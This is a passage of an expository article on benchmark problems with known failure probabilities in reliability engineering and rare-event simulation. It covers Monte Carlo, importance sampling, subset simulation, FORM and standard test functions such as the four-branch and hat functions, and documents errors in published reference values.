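# Benchmark problems with known failure probabilities in reliability engineering and rare-event simulation

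## Why estimators of small probabilities are tested on problems with known answers

Reliability engineering is the study of how likely systems such as bridges and pipelines are to fail. Rare-event simulation is the part of computational statistics that estimates very small probabilities by random sampling. Researchers in both fields test new methods on benchmark problems whose answers they already know, so that they can compare the estimates with the true values. Most of these problems have no practical interest of their own.

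The failure probability is the probability that a random input (such as a set of loads and strengths) or a random path (such as a queue filling and emptying over time) lands in the set of outcomes that count as failure. Structural engineers describe that set with a limit-state function g, which is zero or negative exactly when the system fails. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Limit State Function* gives the example of a steel rod with a cross-section of 10 mm². Its strength R is normally distributed with mean 350 MPa and standard deviation 35 MPa, and the load S is normal with mean 1,500 N and standard deviation 300 N. The rod fails when the load exceeds strength times area, so g = 10R − S. This g is also normal, with mean 2,000 N and standard deviation of about 461 N. The failure probability is therefore Φ(−2000/461) = Φ(−4.34), or about 7.1 × 10⁻⁶, where Φ is the standard normal distribution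 function. The number 4.34 is the reliability index β, which re-expresses the failure probability p as β = −Φ⁻¹(p).

The textbook also simulates the rod two million times and counts 16 failures, so its estimate is 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 12% too high.

### What plain Monte Carlo costs

Plain Monte Carlo draws N independent inputs and takes the fraction that fail. Each draw contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of N draws has variance p(1 − p)/N. The relative error is the standard deviation divided by the probability itself:

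relative error = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np))

For the rod this comes to about 27%, so the 12% error was slightly smaller than typical. When p is small, 1 − p is practically 1, and the relative error is one over the square root of Np, the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁶ that means about 10⁸ samples, which would take 190 years if each evaluation of g were an engineering calculation that ran for one minute. Pagano and Sandmann (2005), in *Efficient Rare Event Simulation*, set a stricter target of a 99% confidence interval reaching no more than 10% either side of the estimate. They calculate that a probability of 10⁻⁹ would require 6.64 × 10¹¹ samples.

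With far fewer samples than this, the simulation usually produces no failures, so the estimate and the observed variance are both zero. The faster methods can break down in ways that are harder to notice than an estimate of zero.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws samples from a changed distribution under which failure is common, then corrects for the change. It gives each sample x that fails a weight equal to the likelihood ratio w(x) = f(x)/q(x), where f is the original density and q is the new one, and gives every other sample a weight of zero. The estimate is the average of these weights over all samples. Its expected value is the true failure probability as long as q is positive wherever f is positive inside the failure set.

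Suppose X is a standard normal variable and failure occurs when X exceeds 4. The failure probability p is Φ(−4), about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. If samples are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 4 instead of 0, about half of them fail, and each failure has weight exp(8 − 4x), which is 0.0003 at the boundary and falls quickly beyond it. The variance of one weighted sample, divided by p², is about 4.5. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 450 samples, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo.

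The ideal q is the original distribution conditional on failure, which is f(x)/p inside the failure set and zero outside. Every sample then fails and every weight equals p, so a single draw gives the answer with zero variance. But as Pagano and Sandmann point out, the formula for this distribution contains p, the quantity being estimated. Practical methods therefore try to approximate the distribution, and a bad approximation can be much worse than sampling from the original distribution, because the weights can vary so much that the variance becomes infinite.

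### Two efficiency criteria

Theorists grade estimators by what happens as the event gets rarer. Let Z be the output of one sample (its weight if it fails, zero otherwise), and let a rarity parameter push p towards zero. The stronger grade is bounded relative error:

lim sup √Var(Z) / p < ∞

A fixed number of samples then gives a fixed accuracy however rare the event becomes. The weaker grade is asymptotic efficiency, also called logarithmic efficiency or asymptotic optimality:

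lim log E[Z²] / log p = 2

Since a variance cannot be negative, E[Z²] is at least p², so the ratio cannot exceed 2. For plain Monte Carlo it equals 1. Bounded relative error implies asymptotic efficiency, but the normal example shows that the reverse does not hold. With a general threshold a in place of 4 and the mean shifted to a, the second moment is exp(a²)Φ(−2a). Dividing this by p² gives a quantity that grows roughly as 1.25a, so the relative error grows without limit, but very slowly. At a = 10 the failure probability is below 10⁻²³, and about 1,200 samples still give a relative error of 10%.

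Strictly speaking, neither grade guarantees anything about a single problem with a fixed p, because both describe a limit, and the constant behind a bounded relative error may be enormous. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues point out in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that the two grades also ignore the computing time per sample. Nor do they guarantee that the sample variance, from which the user calculates the error bar, is a good estimate of the true variance. The accuracy of that estimate depends on higher moments of Z.

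An estimator can also fail a variance-based test and still be accurate in practice. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a normal variable X has a second, much less likely failure region. In one instance, failure means X above 4 or below −8, and the sampler again has mean 4. A draw below −8 would carry so large a weight that the mere possibility of one raises the variance to about 3 × 10¹¹ times p². Judged by that variance, 10% accuracy would require more than 10¹³ samples. But the sampler produces such a draw with probability 2 × 10⁻³³, and the region it misses contributes a negligible share of p, so in practice 450 samples do as well as before.

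### Splitting and subset simulation

Importance sampling needs some idea of where failures lie. Splitting needs only a way to say how close a sample is to failing, which the limit-state function supplies. The idea goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 on particles passing through shielding. The version that structural engineers use, subset simulation, comes from Au and Beck in 2001. It writes the failure probability as a product over nested levels F₁ ⊃ F₂ ⊃ … ⊃ F, each closer to failure than the last:

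p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | last level)

A probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes six factors of 0.1, and 0.1 is easy to estimate. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw N samples from the original distribution and evaluate g at each.
2. Put the first threshold where a chosen fraction of the samples, often 0.1, have a lower value of g. These samples are the survivors, and the fraction is the estimate of the first factor.
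3. Start a Markov chain at each survivor. Each move proposes a small random step and accepts it by a rule that preserves the original distribution, but only if g at the new point is still below the threshold. Otherwise the chain stays where it is. Continue until there are N samples again, all inside the current level.
4. Put the next threshold at the same fraction of the new samples, keep the survivors, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.
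5. Multiply the fractions. The last factor is the share of the final samples that actually fail.

*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) puts the fraction between 0.1 and 0.3. Smaller values make each level itself a rare-event problem, and larger ones require too many levels.

If all samples were independent, each factor of 0.1 would have a relative variance of 9/N, and the six factors together would have 54/N. A 10% error would then take 5,400 samples per level, or about 32,000 in all, instead of 10⁸. Real chains have larger errors because neighbouring samples are correlated. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) reports 100 runs of roughly 30,000 samples each on a problem with a true probability of 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰. The runs averaged 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a standard deviation of about three quarters of that average. Plain Monte Carlo with the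 same number of samples would return zero in all but about four runs in a million. The estimator is also slightly biased, because each level takes its starting points from the one before. According to *Subset sampling method*, a page in the documentation of the open-source uncertainty library OpenTURNS, the bias vanishes as the number of samples grows.

### The first-order reliability method

The first-order reliability method (FORM) estimates the failure probability without sampling. It transforms the inputs to independent standard normal variables, whose joint density depends only on the distance from the origin and decreases with it. The most likely failure point, which engineers call the design point, is therefore the point on the failure boundary nearest the origin. An optimisation routine can often find it in a few dozen evaluations of g. FORM then replaces the boundary with its tangent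 plane at the design point. If the design point lies at distance β from the origin, the probability beyond the plane is Φ(−β), regardless of the number of variables.

FORM is exact for the steel rod because the boundary is a straight line. In general it errs because the boundary curves and because there may be other design points. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, analyses a case with both problems, in which two standard normal variables u₁ and u₂ cause failure when their product exceeds β²/2. The failure set has two branches in opposite corners of the plane, each with its own design point at distance β. For large β the true probability approaches √2 Φ(−β). Approximating one branch with a straight line gives Φ(−β), which is 29% too low, and approximating both gives 2Φ(−β), which is 41% too high. FORM gives no error bar for either estimate.

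### A small error bar around a wrong answer

Sampling methods supply an error bar, but it cannot serve as a check on the result, as another of Breitung's problems shows. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let the system fail if u₁ is at least 4 or u₂ is at least 5. The exact failure probability is 1 − Φ(4)Φ(5), about 3.20 × 10⁻⁵, and the first region accounts for 99% of it. Suppose someone applies importance sampling with 10,000 samples, drawn from a distribution with its mean shifted towards the first region, from one with its mean shifted towards the second, or from an even mixture of the two. The formulas above give the typical outcome in each case.

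| Mean of the sampling distribution | Typical estimate | Reported relative error | Comparison with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1% | 1% too low |
| (0, 5) | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4% | about 110 times too low |
| Even mixture of both | 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1% | correct |

The sampler with mean (0, 5) misses 99% of the failure probability. Its error bar is still narrower than that of the mixture, whose estimate is correct, so anyone comparing the two by their reported errors would choose the wrong one.

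The bad estimate is also unbiased. About one run in four will include a draw with u₁ above 4, but u₂ is nearly always near 5 in such a draw, so its weight is about as small as the others and nobody would notice it. The weight becomes large only if u₁ exceeds 4 while u₂ falls back to zero, which happens about once in 10¹¹ draws. Those few draws, with weights in the hundreds of thousands, make the average over all conceivable runs correct, but in practice every run will miss them and give a wrong estimate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a version of this for a normal variable with two failure regions, and Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that standard diagnostic checks can miss it.

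Someone might aim at (0, 5) because a search led there. In Breitung's problem, g is the smaller of two functions. The first depends on u₁ and falls gently from 0.85 at the origin to 0.5 at u₁ = 3.5, then steeply to zero at u₁ = 4. The second depends on u₂ and falls steeply from 2.3 at the origin to 0.3 at u₂ = 2, then gently to zero at u₂ = 5. Near the origin, a large u₂ therefore seems more dangerous than a large u₁.

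Subset simulation follows these slopes. With Breitung's settings of 500 samples per level and a fraction of 0.1, the first 50 survivors divide about evenly between large u₁ and large u₂. The next threshold is near 0.27, and a sample can get below it only with u₂ above 2.3 or u₁ above 3.7. The first condition is about a hundred times more probable, so on average only half a sample among the next 50 survivors lies in the u₁ direction, the one that matters for the estimate. A run that loses this direction cannot recover it with small steps. It continues to u₂ = 5, stops normally and returns an estimate near Φ(−5). *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) reports the same behaviour on a piecewise linear function, where the algorithm reached the failure region and met its stopping condition but severely underestimated the reference probability.

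Repeating the run helps only to a limited extent, because averaging runs that miss design points leaves the estimate too low. Breitung also ran subset simulation 50 times on a problem with four equally likely design points. Nine runs found all four, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single point.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. Bai and colleagues argue that covering every region is often unnecessary, and the first row of the table supports them, since missing the minor region loses 1% of the probability. They prove that when one region is the most likely by a clear enough margin, sampling aimed at it alone gives accurate estimates as the event becomes rarer, provided the sample size does not grow exponentially. They also acknowledge the result's limits. If a normal variable fails above 4 or below −4.04, the second region's share of the probability eventually becomes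 negligible as failure gets rarer, but here it is still 46%, and a run of 1,000 samples aimed at the first region will miss all of it. When two regions are equally likely, the loss does not shrink as the event becomes rarer. In their test on a ten-step random walk that may cross a barrier on either side, the one-sided sampler gave 9.4 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval of ±7%, while a much longer simulation gave 1.90 × 10⁻⁷.

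The theorem also assumes that someone has found the most likely region, which a run cannot confirm. Much stronger guarantees exist when the regions are known in advance. For a failure set made up of J known regions, *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (2017) constructs an estimator that covers them all and has a non-asymptotic bound of √((J − 1)/N) on its relative error at any p. Better diagnostics may help in the remaining cases, and *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) proposes some for sampling distributions that are not optimal. But finding out which errors a diagnostic detects requires testing it on a problem whose answer is known independently.

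### What makes a problem useful as a test

A benchmark problem first needs a reference answer that is more trustworthy than the methods being tested. In the two-region problem, the answer comes from a formula. In other problems it comes from an exact computation or a very long simulation, and its error must be small compared with the errors being measured. The reference answer must also be independent of the methods being tested. If subset simulation supplies the reference value and misses a failure region, every later method that misses the same region will look accurate.

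A test problem is much more useful if it has a parameter that controls how rare the event is, such as the distance β or the capacity of a buffer in a queue. At moderate values of the parameter, plain Monte Carlo is practical and can check both the reference value and the code, as it did with the two million simulated rods. Making the event rarer then shows how fast the relative error grows over the range that engineers care about, which the asymptotic criteria do not cover.

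A test problem should also contain a difficulty whose cause is known. Breitung complains that many papers on subset simulation use examples much like one standard, well-behaved case, and success on these is weak evidence of success on harder shapes. In the two-region problem, the difficulty comes from the slopes of g near the origin. It can be removed by writing g as the smaller of 4 − u₁ and 5 − u₂, which leaves the failure set and the answer unchanged but makes the slopes lead to the correct region. If a method succeeds on this version and fails on the other, the slopes are the cause. Some difficulties are much harder to foresee. For example, a change of distribution that works well for a single queue can fail badly for two queues in series.

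## How reference probabilities are obtained and how exact they must be

Reference values can come from formulas, exact computations or very long simulations, which differ in how much work they take and in the errors they are prone to. Many of the examples here come from *Reliability problems*, an online collection of 29 problems that TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, assembled for the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019, a competition between methods. The problems have labels such as RP107.

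### Closed formulas

The simplest failure set is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary. For independent standard normal inputs and a boundary at distance β from the origin, FORM's formula p = Φ(−β) is exact. It gives 1.35 × 10⁻³ for β = 3 and 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ for β = 5. The failure set of RP107 is a half-space in ten dimensions, where failure occurs when the sum of the ten variables exceeds 5√10. That sum divided by √10 is standard normal, so p = Φ(−5).

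A second formula covers failure outside a ball of radius r centred on the origin. The squared distance from the origin follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of variables, so p is the chance that such a variable exceeds r². In two dimensions the distance ρ has density ρ exp(−ρ²/2), and integrating from r upwards gives

p = exp(−r²/2)

Setting p to 10⁻⁶ gives r = √(2 ln 10⁶) = 5.26. For any even n the formula is

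p = exp(−r²/2) × Σ (r²/2)ᵏ / k!, with k running from 0 to n/2 − 1

With the radius still at 5.26, the extra terms raise the failure probability to 2 × 10⁻³ in ten dimensions and to nearly 1 in a hundred. The radius therefore has to grow with the dimension to keep p at 10⁻⁶.

| Number of variables n | √n | Radius r for p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 5.26 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 6.85 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 13.50 |
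| 1,000 | 31.6 | 35.03 |

In high dimensions, a sample's distance from the origin averages about √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 regardless of n. The radius that gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ therefore approaches √n + 3.36. FORM uses only the distance to the boundary, so it estimates 7 × 10⁻⁸ in two dimensions and 8 × 10⁻⁴² in a hundred, although the true probability is 10⁻⁶ in both cases.

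Formulas are quick to evaluate, but careless arithmetic can give wrong results. Double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a program that computes 1 − Φ(9) returns exactly zero, while the equivalent Φ(−9) correctly gives 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹. Published values can also be inexact when a formula exists but wasn't used. The TNO repository lists RP107 at 2.92 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 2% above the exact value, Φ(−5).

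### Integration, linear equations and enumeration

When no formula exists, numerical integration often does nearly as well, provided the problem has few variables or can be reduced to few. In RP111, which TNO takes from Breitung, two standard normal variables cause failure when the absolute value of their product exceeds 12.5. If the first variable equals x, the second must lie further from zero than 12.5/|x|, which has probability 2Φ(−12.5/|x|). Averaging over x, and using the symmetry around zero, leaves a single integral:

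p = 4 ∫ φ(x) Φ(−12.5/x) dx, with x running from 0 to ∞

Here φ is the standard normal density. The integral comes to 8.03 × 10⁻⁷, and a few hundred points are enough to compute it to many digits.

The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. A common mistake is to let the routine stop at a fixed absolute error tolerance. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁸ and the true probability is 10⁻⁹, an estimate of zero meets it.

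For random paths, the exact method is often a set of linear equations. A finite Markov chain is a random process with finitely many states, in which the next step depends only on the current state. Take a queue that gains a customer with probability ¼ at each step and loses one with probability ¾. Let hᵢ be the chance that it reaches 12 customers before it empties, starting from i. Looking one step ahead gives

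hᵢ = ¼ hᵢ₊₁ + ¾ hᵢ₋₁ for i = 1 to 11, with h₀ = 0 and h₁₂ = 1

The solution is hᵢ = (3ⁱ − 1)/(3¹² − 1), so a queue that starts with one customer fills up with probability 2/531,440, or 3.76 × 10⁻⁶. Larger chains rarely have a closed-form solution, but a computer can solve the equations if there are not too many. There is one unknown per state, and a system of ten queues, each with room for 12 customers, has 13¹⁰ states, about 1.4 × 10¹¹. If a queue has no upper limit, the analyst must truncate it at some length and show that this has a negligible effect on the result. Iterative solvers again raise the problem of absolute errors, since they may stop while the smallest probabilities still have large relative errors.

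Full enumeration suits systems of components that either work or fail. A program checks every combination of working and failed components and adds up the probabilities of those in which the system fails. With m components there are 2ᵐ combinations. At a hundred million combinations per second, 40 components take about three hours and 60 take more than 350 years. Adding the probabilities of the failing combinations keeps nearly full precision, but subtracting the total probability of the working ones from 1 loses digits in the same way as computing 1 − Φ(9).

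### Conditional Monte Carlo and brute-force simulation

Some problems have too many variables for a grid, but part of the calculation can still be done exactly. Conditional Monte Carlo draws only some of the inputs at random, computes the exact probability of failure given each draw, and averages these probabilities. Plain Monte Carlo instead draws all the inputs and averages 1s for failure and 0s for survival. Both averages have the same expected value, but for the same number of draws the variance of the conditional one is never larger, because the exact step removes the randomness of the remaining inputs.

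For the steel rod in the TU Delft textbook, conditional Monte Carlo draws only the load S and records the probability that the strength falls below S/10, which is Φ((S/10 − 350)/35). About 5.6 million loads give a relative error of 1%, compared with 1.4 billion simulated rods for plain Monte Carlo. Drawing the strength instead and treating the load exactly takes about 26 million draws. *Efficient Monte Carlo methods for estimating failure probabilities*, by Alban, Darji and colleagues, combines conditional Monte Carlo with stratified and Latin hypercube sampling, which spread samples more evenly, for safety assessments of nuclear power plants. The main danger is a mistake in the conditional formula, because it distorts every draw in the same way and the error bar stays narrow.

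Brute-force simulation requires a fast g but no insight into the problem. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 1/(pε²) samples for a relative error of ε, so an error of 1% takes 10⁴/p samples, or 10¹⁰ at p = 10⁻⁶. OpenTURNS's *Check reliability problems reference probabilities* reports five-minute simulations of each of 26 problems. Five minutes allowed 1.8 billion evaluations of RP31, a short formula in two variables, but only 54 million of RP63, which has a hundred variables. At those speeds, 10¹⁰ evaluations would take about half an hour for RP31 and 16 hours for RP63. They would take 19,000 years for an engineering model that runs for one minute, which is one reason why most benchmark problems are simple formulas.

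### How exact a reference must be

An error in the reference probability changes the measured error of every method and can reverse their ranking. *otbenchmark* (Fekhari, Baudin and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the OpenTURNS benchmark package, tests four methods on RP107 against TNO's reference value of 2.92 × 10⁻⁷. FORM returned 2.867 × 10⁻⁷, which is correct to every digit shown, and importance sampling centred on FORM's design point returned 2.896 × 10⁻⁷, which is 1% too high. Measured against TNO's value, however, FORM is off by 1.8% and importance sampling by 0.8%, so importance sampling ranks above FORM even though its estimate is less accurate.

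The required accuracy of the reference depends on the comparison. Suppose each run of a method has a relative error of 10%. A reference that is off by 3% raises the typical apparent error of a single run only to about 10.4%. But researchers usually repeat a method many times to check for bias. The mean of 100 runs has a relative error of only 1%, so the same 3% would look like strong evidence of bias in an unbiased method. More runs make the false evidence stronger, because the reference error does not average out. The reference error should therefore be several times smaller than the error of the mean, and smaller than any difference between methods that the benchmark is meant to detect.

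With brute-force sampling, reducing the reference error from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of samples by 100, to 10¹² at p = 10⁻⁶. Even a very fast function takes about two days to evaluate that many times.

A reference probability looks more precise than it is when reported as a reliability index β. Rounding β to two decimals can shift it by up to 0.005, which near β = 5 changes the failure probability p by 2.6%, too much for a reference that must be accurate to 1%. If β is rounded to one decimal and reported as 5.0, the true p could be up to 29% higher or 23% lower than Φ(−5).

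### Using knowledge that the contestants lack

It is fair to compute a reference from a formula even when the methods under test can only evaluate g point by point, because the reference only has to be correct. The restrictions on the methods are there to measure what they can find out under realistic conditions. According to Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019's *Challenge problems*, contestants could evaluate each function at most 10,000 times and did not see the formula. On RP107, the expected number of failures in that many plain Monte Carlo samples is 0.003, while the organisers could read the answer from a table of the normal distribution.

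Even without a full formula, p can be bounded if g can only fall as any load increases. Every combination of loads heavier than a known failure then also fails, and every combination lighter than a known safe point is also safe. A set of such points therefore gives lower and upper bounds on p. *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of exceedance probabilities under monotonicity constraints* (Bousquet, 2012) develops estimates for problems of this kind. Bounds are especially useful for a reference because they are certain to contain p, whereas a confidence interval may miss it.

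### Why two methods are better than one long run

Running a simulation for longer reduces only its random error. It does not correct a wrong standard deviation in the program or an exponent miscopied from the result. Two methods that work differently are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount, so agreement between them rules out most such mistakes.

For RP111, OpenTURNS's simulation of 1.55 billion samples gave 7.85 × 10⁻⁷ with a relative error of 2.9%. The integral gives 8.03 × 10⁻⁷, which is within that error. The simulation is too imprecise to serve as a reference by itself, but it would have revealed the mistake if the derivation of the integral had missed a factor of two, for example by ignoring negative values of the second variable.

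The methods must be independent, though. In tests by Fekhari and colleagues, three of the five methods gave a failure probability of zero for RP75, in which failure occurs when the product of two normal variables exceeds 3. The true value is about 1%. The three methods were FORM, a variant of FORM that allows for curvature, and importance sampling centred on FORM's design point, so they all depended on the same search for that point. Methods that use the same program for g are also exposed to the same bugs, even if they sample differently.

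### What public collections record

Each entry in the TNO repository gives the failure probability, usually to three digits, along with the reliability index and a literature source, but not the error in the probability or the method used to compute it. According to a general note, users should expect small differences in the second decimal because most values come from numerical methods with stopping criteria. Several entries have much larger errors.

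| Problem | Recorded by TNO | Better value | Source of the better value | Error of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP31 | 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.23 × 10⁻³ | simulation | 18 times too low |
| RP14 | 7.52 × 10⁻³ | 7.71 × 10⁻⁴ | simulation | 10 times too high |
| RP25 | 6.14 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.18 × 10⁻⁵ | simulation | 7 times too low |
| RP75 | 1.07 × 10⁻² | 9.82 × 10⁻³ | simulation | 9% too high |
| RP111 | 7.65 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.03 × 10⁻⁷ | integral | 5% too low |
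| RP107 | 2.92 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | formula | 2% too high |

The simulated values come from OpenTURNS. Two further entries are internally inconsistent. RP55 is listed with a probability of 0.36 and a reliability index of −0.15, but that index corresponds to a probability of 0.56. The two numbers for RP202 differ by a factor of five.

Such errors can go uncorrected for years. Fekhari and colleagues write that a benchmark without an accurate reference is "worthless", yet their paper repeats TNO's value for RP14 two pages before a table in which all five methods give between 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 9.0 × 10⁻⁴. They included the table to demonstrate the software. OpenTURNS's *ReliabilityProblem14* is the same problem as TNO's, with the same formula and input distributions. The package's developers have since changed the value to 7.7285 × 10⁻⁴.

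The OpenTURNS package stores each reference probability as a single number, with no field for its uncertainty. *ReliabilityBenchmarkProblem* specifies the exact probability, to 15 digits or more if possible, and otherwise allows a value from a large simulation. *Benchmark the reliability solvers on the problems* therefore lists 0.0007897927545597477 for RP8 and 0.00077285 for RP14, both under the heading "exact", and users can only guess from the number of digits which one is exact.

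The package's developers checked the stored values against their five-minute simulations. Eight of the 26 fell outside the 95% confidence interval, where chance alone would produce about one. None of the eight is off by more than 2%, and two differ from the simulation only because of rounding. All eight have probabilities above 6 × 10⁻⁴, where the simulations were precise. The check is much weaker for rare events. For the four problems with probabilities below 10⁻⁶, the intervals extended 6% to 16% either side of the estimate, and the wrong values for RP107 and RP111 both passed.

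Wicaksono and Hecht (2023) describe the benchmark page of UQWorld, a community site for uncertainty quantification, as a selection of test functions with MATLAB code. Their own Python library, *UQTestFuns*, keeps fuller records of reference values. Its page on the four-branch function, a common test with two variables, lists published estimates with their methods, sources and, in most cases, sample sizes, and it gives relative errors for some. One estimate of about 4.4 × 10⁻³ is listed with 10⁸ samples and a relative error of 1.5%, and another with 10⁶ samples and an error of 0.15%. Readers can check these errors only because the page includes the sample sizes. The formula for plain Monte Carlo gives 0.15% for 10⁸ samples and 1.5% for 10⁶, so somebody has almost certainly swapped the two errors.

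## Test functions used in structural reliability

Each standard test function in structural reliability poses a known difficulty, such as a sharply curved boundary between safety and failure or a failure set split into several regions. The inputs below are independent standard normal variables unless stated otherwise.

Several of the two-variable functions become much simpler after a rotation by 45 degrees:

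s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

The new coordinates s and d are also independent standard normal variables, so the rotation leaves the failure probability unchanged.

### Curved boundaries

RP22, a tutorial problem in the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019, has a gently curved boundary:

g = 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/√2 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)²

In rotated coordinates, the system fails when s is at least 2.5 + 0.2d², so the boundary is a parabola that bends away from the origin. FORM replaces it with a straight line at distance 2.5 and gives a failure probability of Φ(−2.5) = 6.21 × 10⁻³. Integrating over d gives 4.21 × 10⁻³, so the FORM estimate is 48% too high.

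The boundary of RP31 is much sharper. Its function is g = 2 − x₂ + (4x₁)⁴, and the failure set is a narrow spike. At x₁ = 0, failure requires x₂ to reach 2, but at x₁ = 0.3 it requires 4.07. FORM replaces the boundary with its tangent line at the tip of the spike and gives 2.28 × 10⁻², seven times the true value of 3.23 × 10⁻³.

### The four-branch function

The four-branch function describes a series system, which fails as soon as any one of its components fails. It is the smallest of four expressions:

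- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- (x₁ − x₂) + 6/√2
- (x₂ − x₁) + 6/√2

In rotated coordinates, the two linear expressions become √2(3 + d) and √2(3 − d), so they produce failure when |d| is at least 3. The two curved ones produce failure when |s| is at least 3 + 0.2d². The linear branches alone therefore contribute 2Φ(−3) = 2.70 × 10⁻³. Adding the failures that only the curved branches cause gives

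p = 2Φ(−3) + 4 ∫ φ(t) Φ(−3 − 0.2t²) dt, with t running from 0 to 3

The second term is 1.76 × 10⁻³, and the total is 4.46 × 10⁻³.

This probability is large enough for plain Monte Carlo to check within seconds. The problem is difficult because all four branches have a design point at distance 3. FORM with a single tangent plane gives 1.35 × 10⁻³, which is 70% too low, while summing the estimates from four planes gives a value 21% too high. Importance sampling centred on one design point will usually miss the other three regions.

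The origin of the four-branch function is uncertain. UQTestFuns cites Katsuki's work from 1994, while OpenTURNS's *FourBranchSerialSystemReliability* cites Waarts's 2000 thesis. The function's constants also vary, and replacing 6/√2 with 7/√2 moves the straight boundaries from a distance of 3 to 3.5 from the origin and halves the failure probability, to 2.22 × 10⁻³.

RP55 is a looser variant with inputs that are uniform between −1 and 1. In TNO's printed version, all four expressions depend only on x₁ − x₂, whereas two of the original four also contain x₁ + x₂, so a sign was perhaps lost in copying. The printed version reduces to one variable and has an exact failure probability of 0.560. The entry gives two inconsistent numbers, and this result shows that the reliability index is the correct one for the printed formula.

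### The hat function

The hat function is

g = 20 − (x₁ − x₂)² − 8(x₁ + x₂ − 4)³

Solving g = 0 for s shows that the system fails when

s ≥ [4 + ∛(2.5 − d²/4)]/√2

At d = 0, the boundary is at s = 3.79. As |d| increases, the boundary drops slowly at first, then steeply near |d| = 3.16, where the expression under the cube root changes sign, and reaches s = 2.02 at |d| = 4. Integration gives a failure probability of 1.07 × 10⁻⁴, and 16% of it comes from the parts beyond |d| = 3.16, where only 0.16% of all samples fall. FORM misses these parts and gives 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, 29% too low.

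Sudret, Moustapha and Marelli (2021), in *Surrogate models and active learning for reliability analysis*, used the hat function to demonstrate surrogate models, which are fast approximations of g fitted to a few evaluations. Their first surrogate gave a failure probability of 4.43 × 10⁻⁴, with bounds of 7.70 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.52 × 10⁻². Further evaluations near the estimated boundary improve the fit.

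The Gayton hat function has a similar name but is a different function. UQTestFuns' *Gayton Hat Function* gives its formula as 0.5(u₁ − 2)² − 1.5(u₂ − 5)³ − 3. Both functions contain a square and a cube, but no rotation turns one into the other.

### Two swapped entries in a benchmark table

A lecture by Sudret, Moustapha and Marelli includes a table of 20 benchmark problems, with failure probabilities of 3.85 × 10⁻⁴ for "4-branch series" and 4.40 × 10⁻³ for the hat function. The three researchers published the full benchmark in *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), which lists the same values for both problems.

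The value for the four-branch function cannot be right, because the linear branches alone contribute seven times as much. Changing the constant 6/√2 would not fix this, since the curved branches contribute at least 1.76 × 10⁻³ wherever the linear branches lie. The value for the hat function is 41 times the one the lecture gives 19 slides earlier for standard normal inputs.

Swapping the two names explains both numbers. The value 4.40 × 10⁻³ is 1.3% below the exact result for the four-branch function and close to the published estimates that UQTestFuns collects. The value 3.85 × 10⁻⁴ does not fit the hat function with standard normal inputs, but raising the mean of both inputs from 0 to 0.25 gives 3.87 × 10⁻⁴. Both differences are consistent with the relative error of about 1% in the benchmark's reference simulations. The shifted mean is an inference from the numbers, but such a round value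 is unlikely to match by chance.

The paper's results also suggest that the labels of problems 12 and 13 are swapped. Moustapha and colleagues ran importance sampling centred on a single design point, a method that should fail on the four-branch function. They report that it failed on problem 13, labelled as the hat function, but do not list problem 12, labelled as the four-branch series, among its failures.

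If only the names are wrong, the paper's comparisons of methods are unaffected, because the program scored each function against its own reference value. But for readers who copy 3.85 × 10⁻⁴ as the reference for the four-branch function, a perfect estimate will look almost 12 times too high.

### Four regions and a very small probability

RP111 fails when |x₁x₂| reaches 12.5, so it has one failure region in each quadrant. Each region has its design point at distance 5 from the origin and contributes a quarter of the total failure probability of 8.03 × 10⁻⁷. An approximation with one tangent plane gives 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which is 64% too low, and one with four planes gives a result 43% too high.

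The search for a design point can also fail at the start. Such searches usually begin at the origin and follow the gradient of g, but the gradient of x₁x₂ is zero there. This probably explains why FORM and two methods that depend on it returned zero for RP75, which contains the same product.

Breitung gives a formula for the exact probability that a product of two normal variables exceeds a threshold, but the formula is actually the probability density at the threshold. The ratio of the two approaches 1 as the threshold grows, but for RP111 the formula gives a reference value about 4% too high.

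### A hundred variables

RP63 has a simple formula in a hundred variables:

g = 0.1(x₂² + x₃² + … + x₁₀₀²) − x₁ − 4.5

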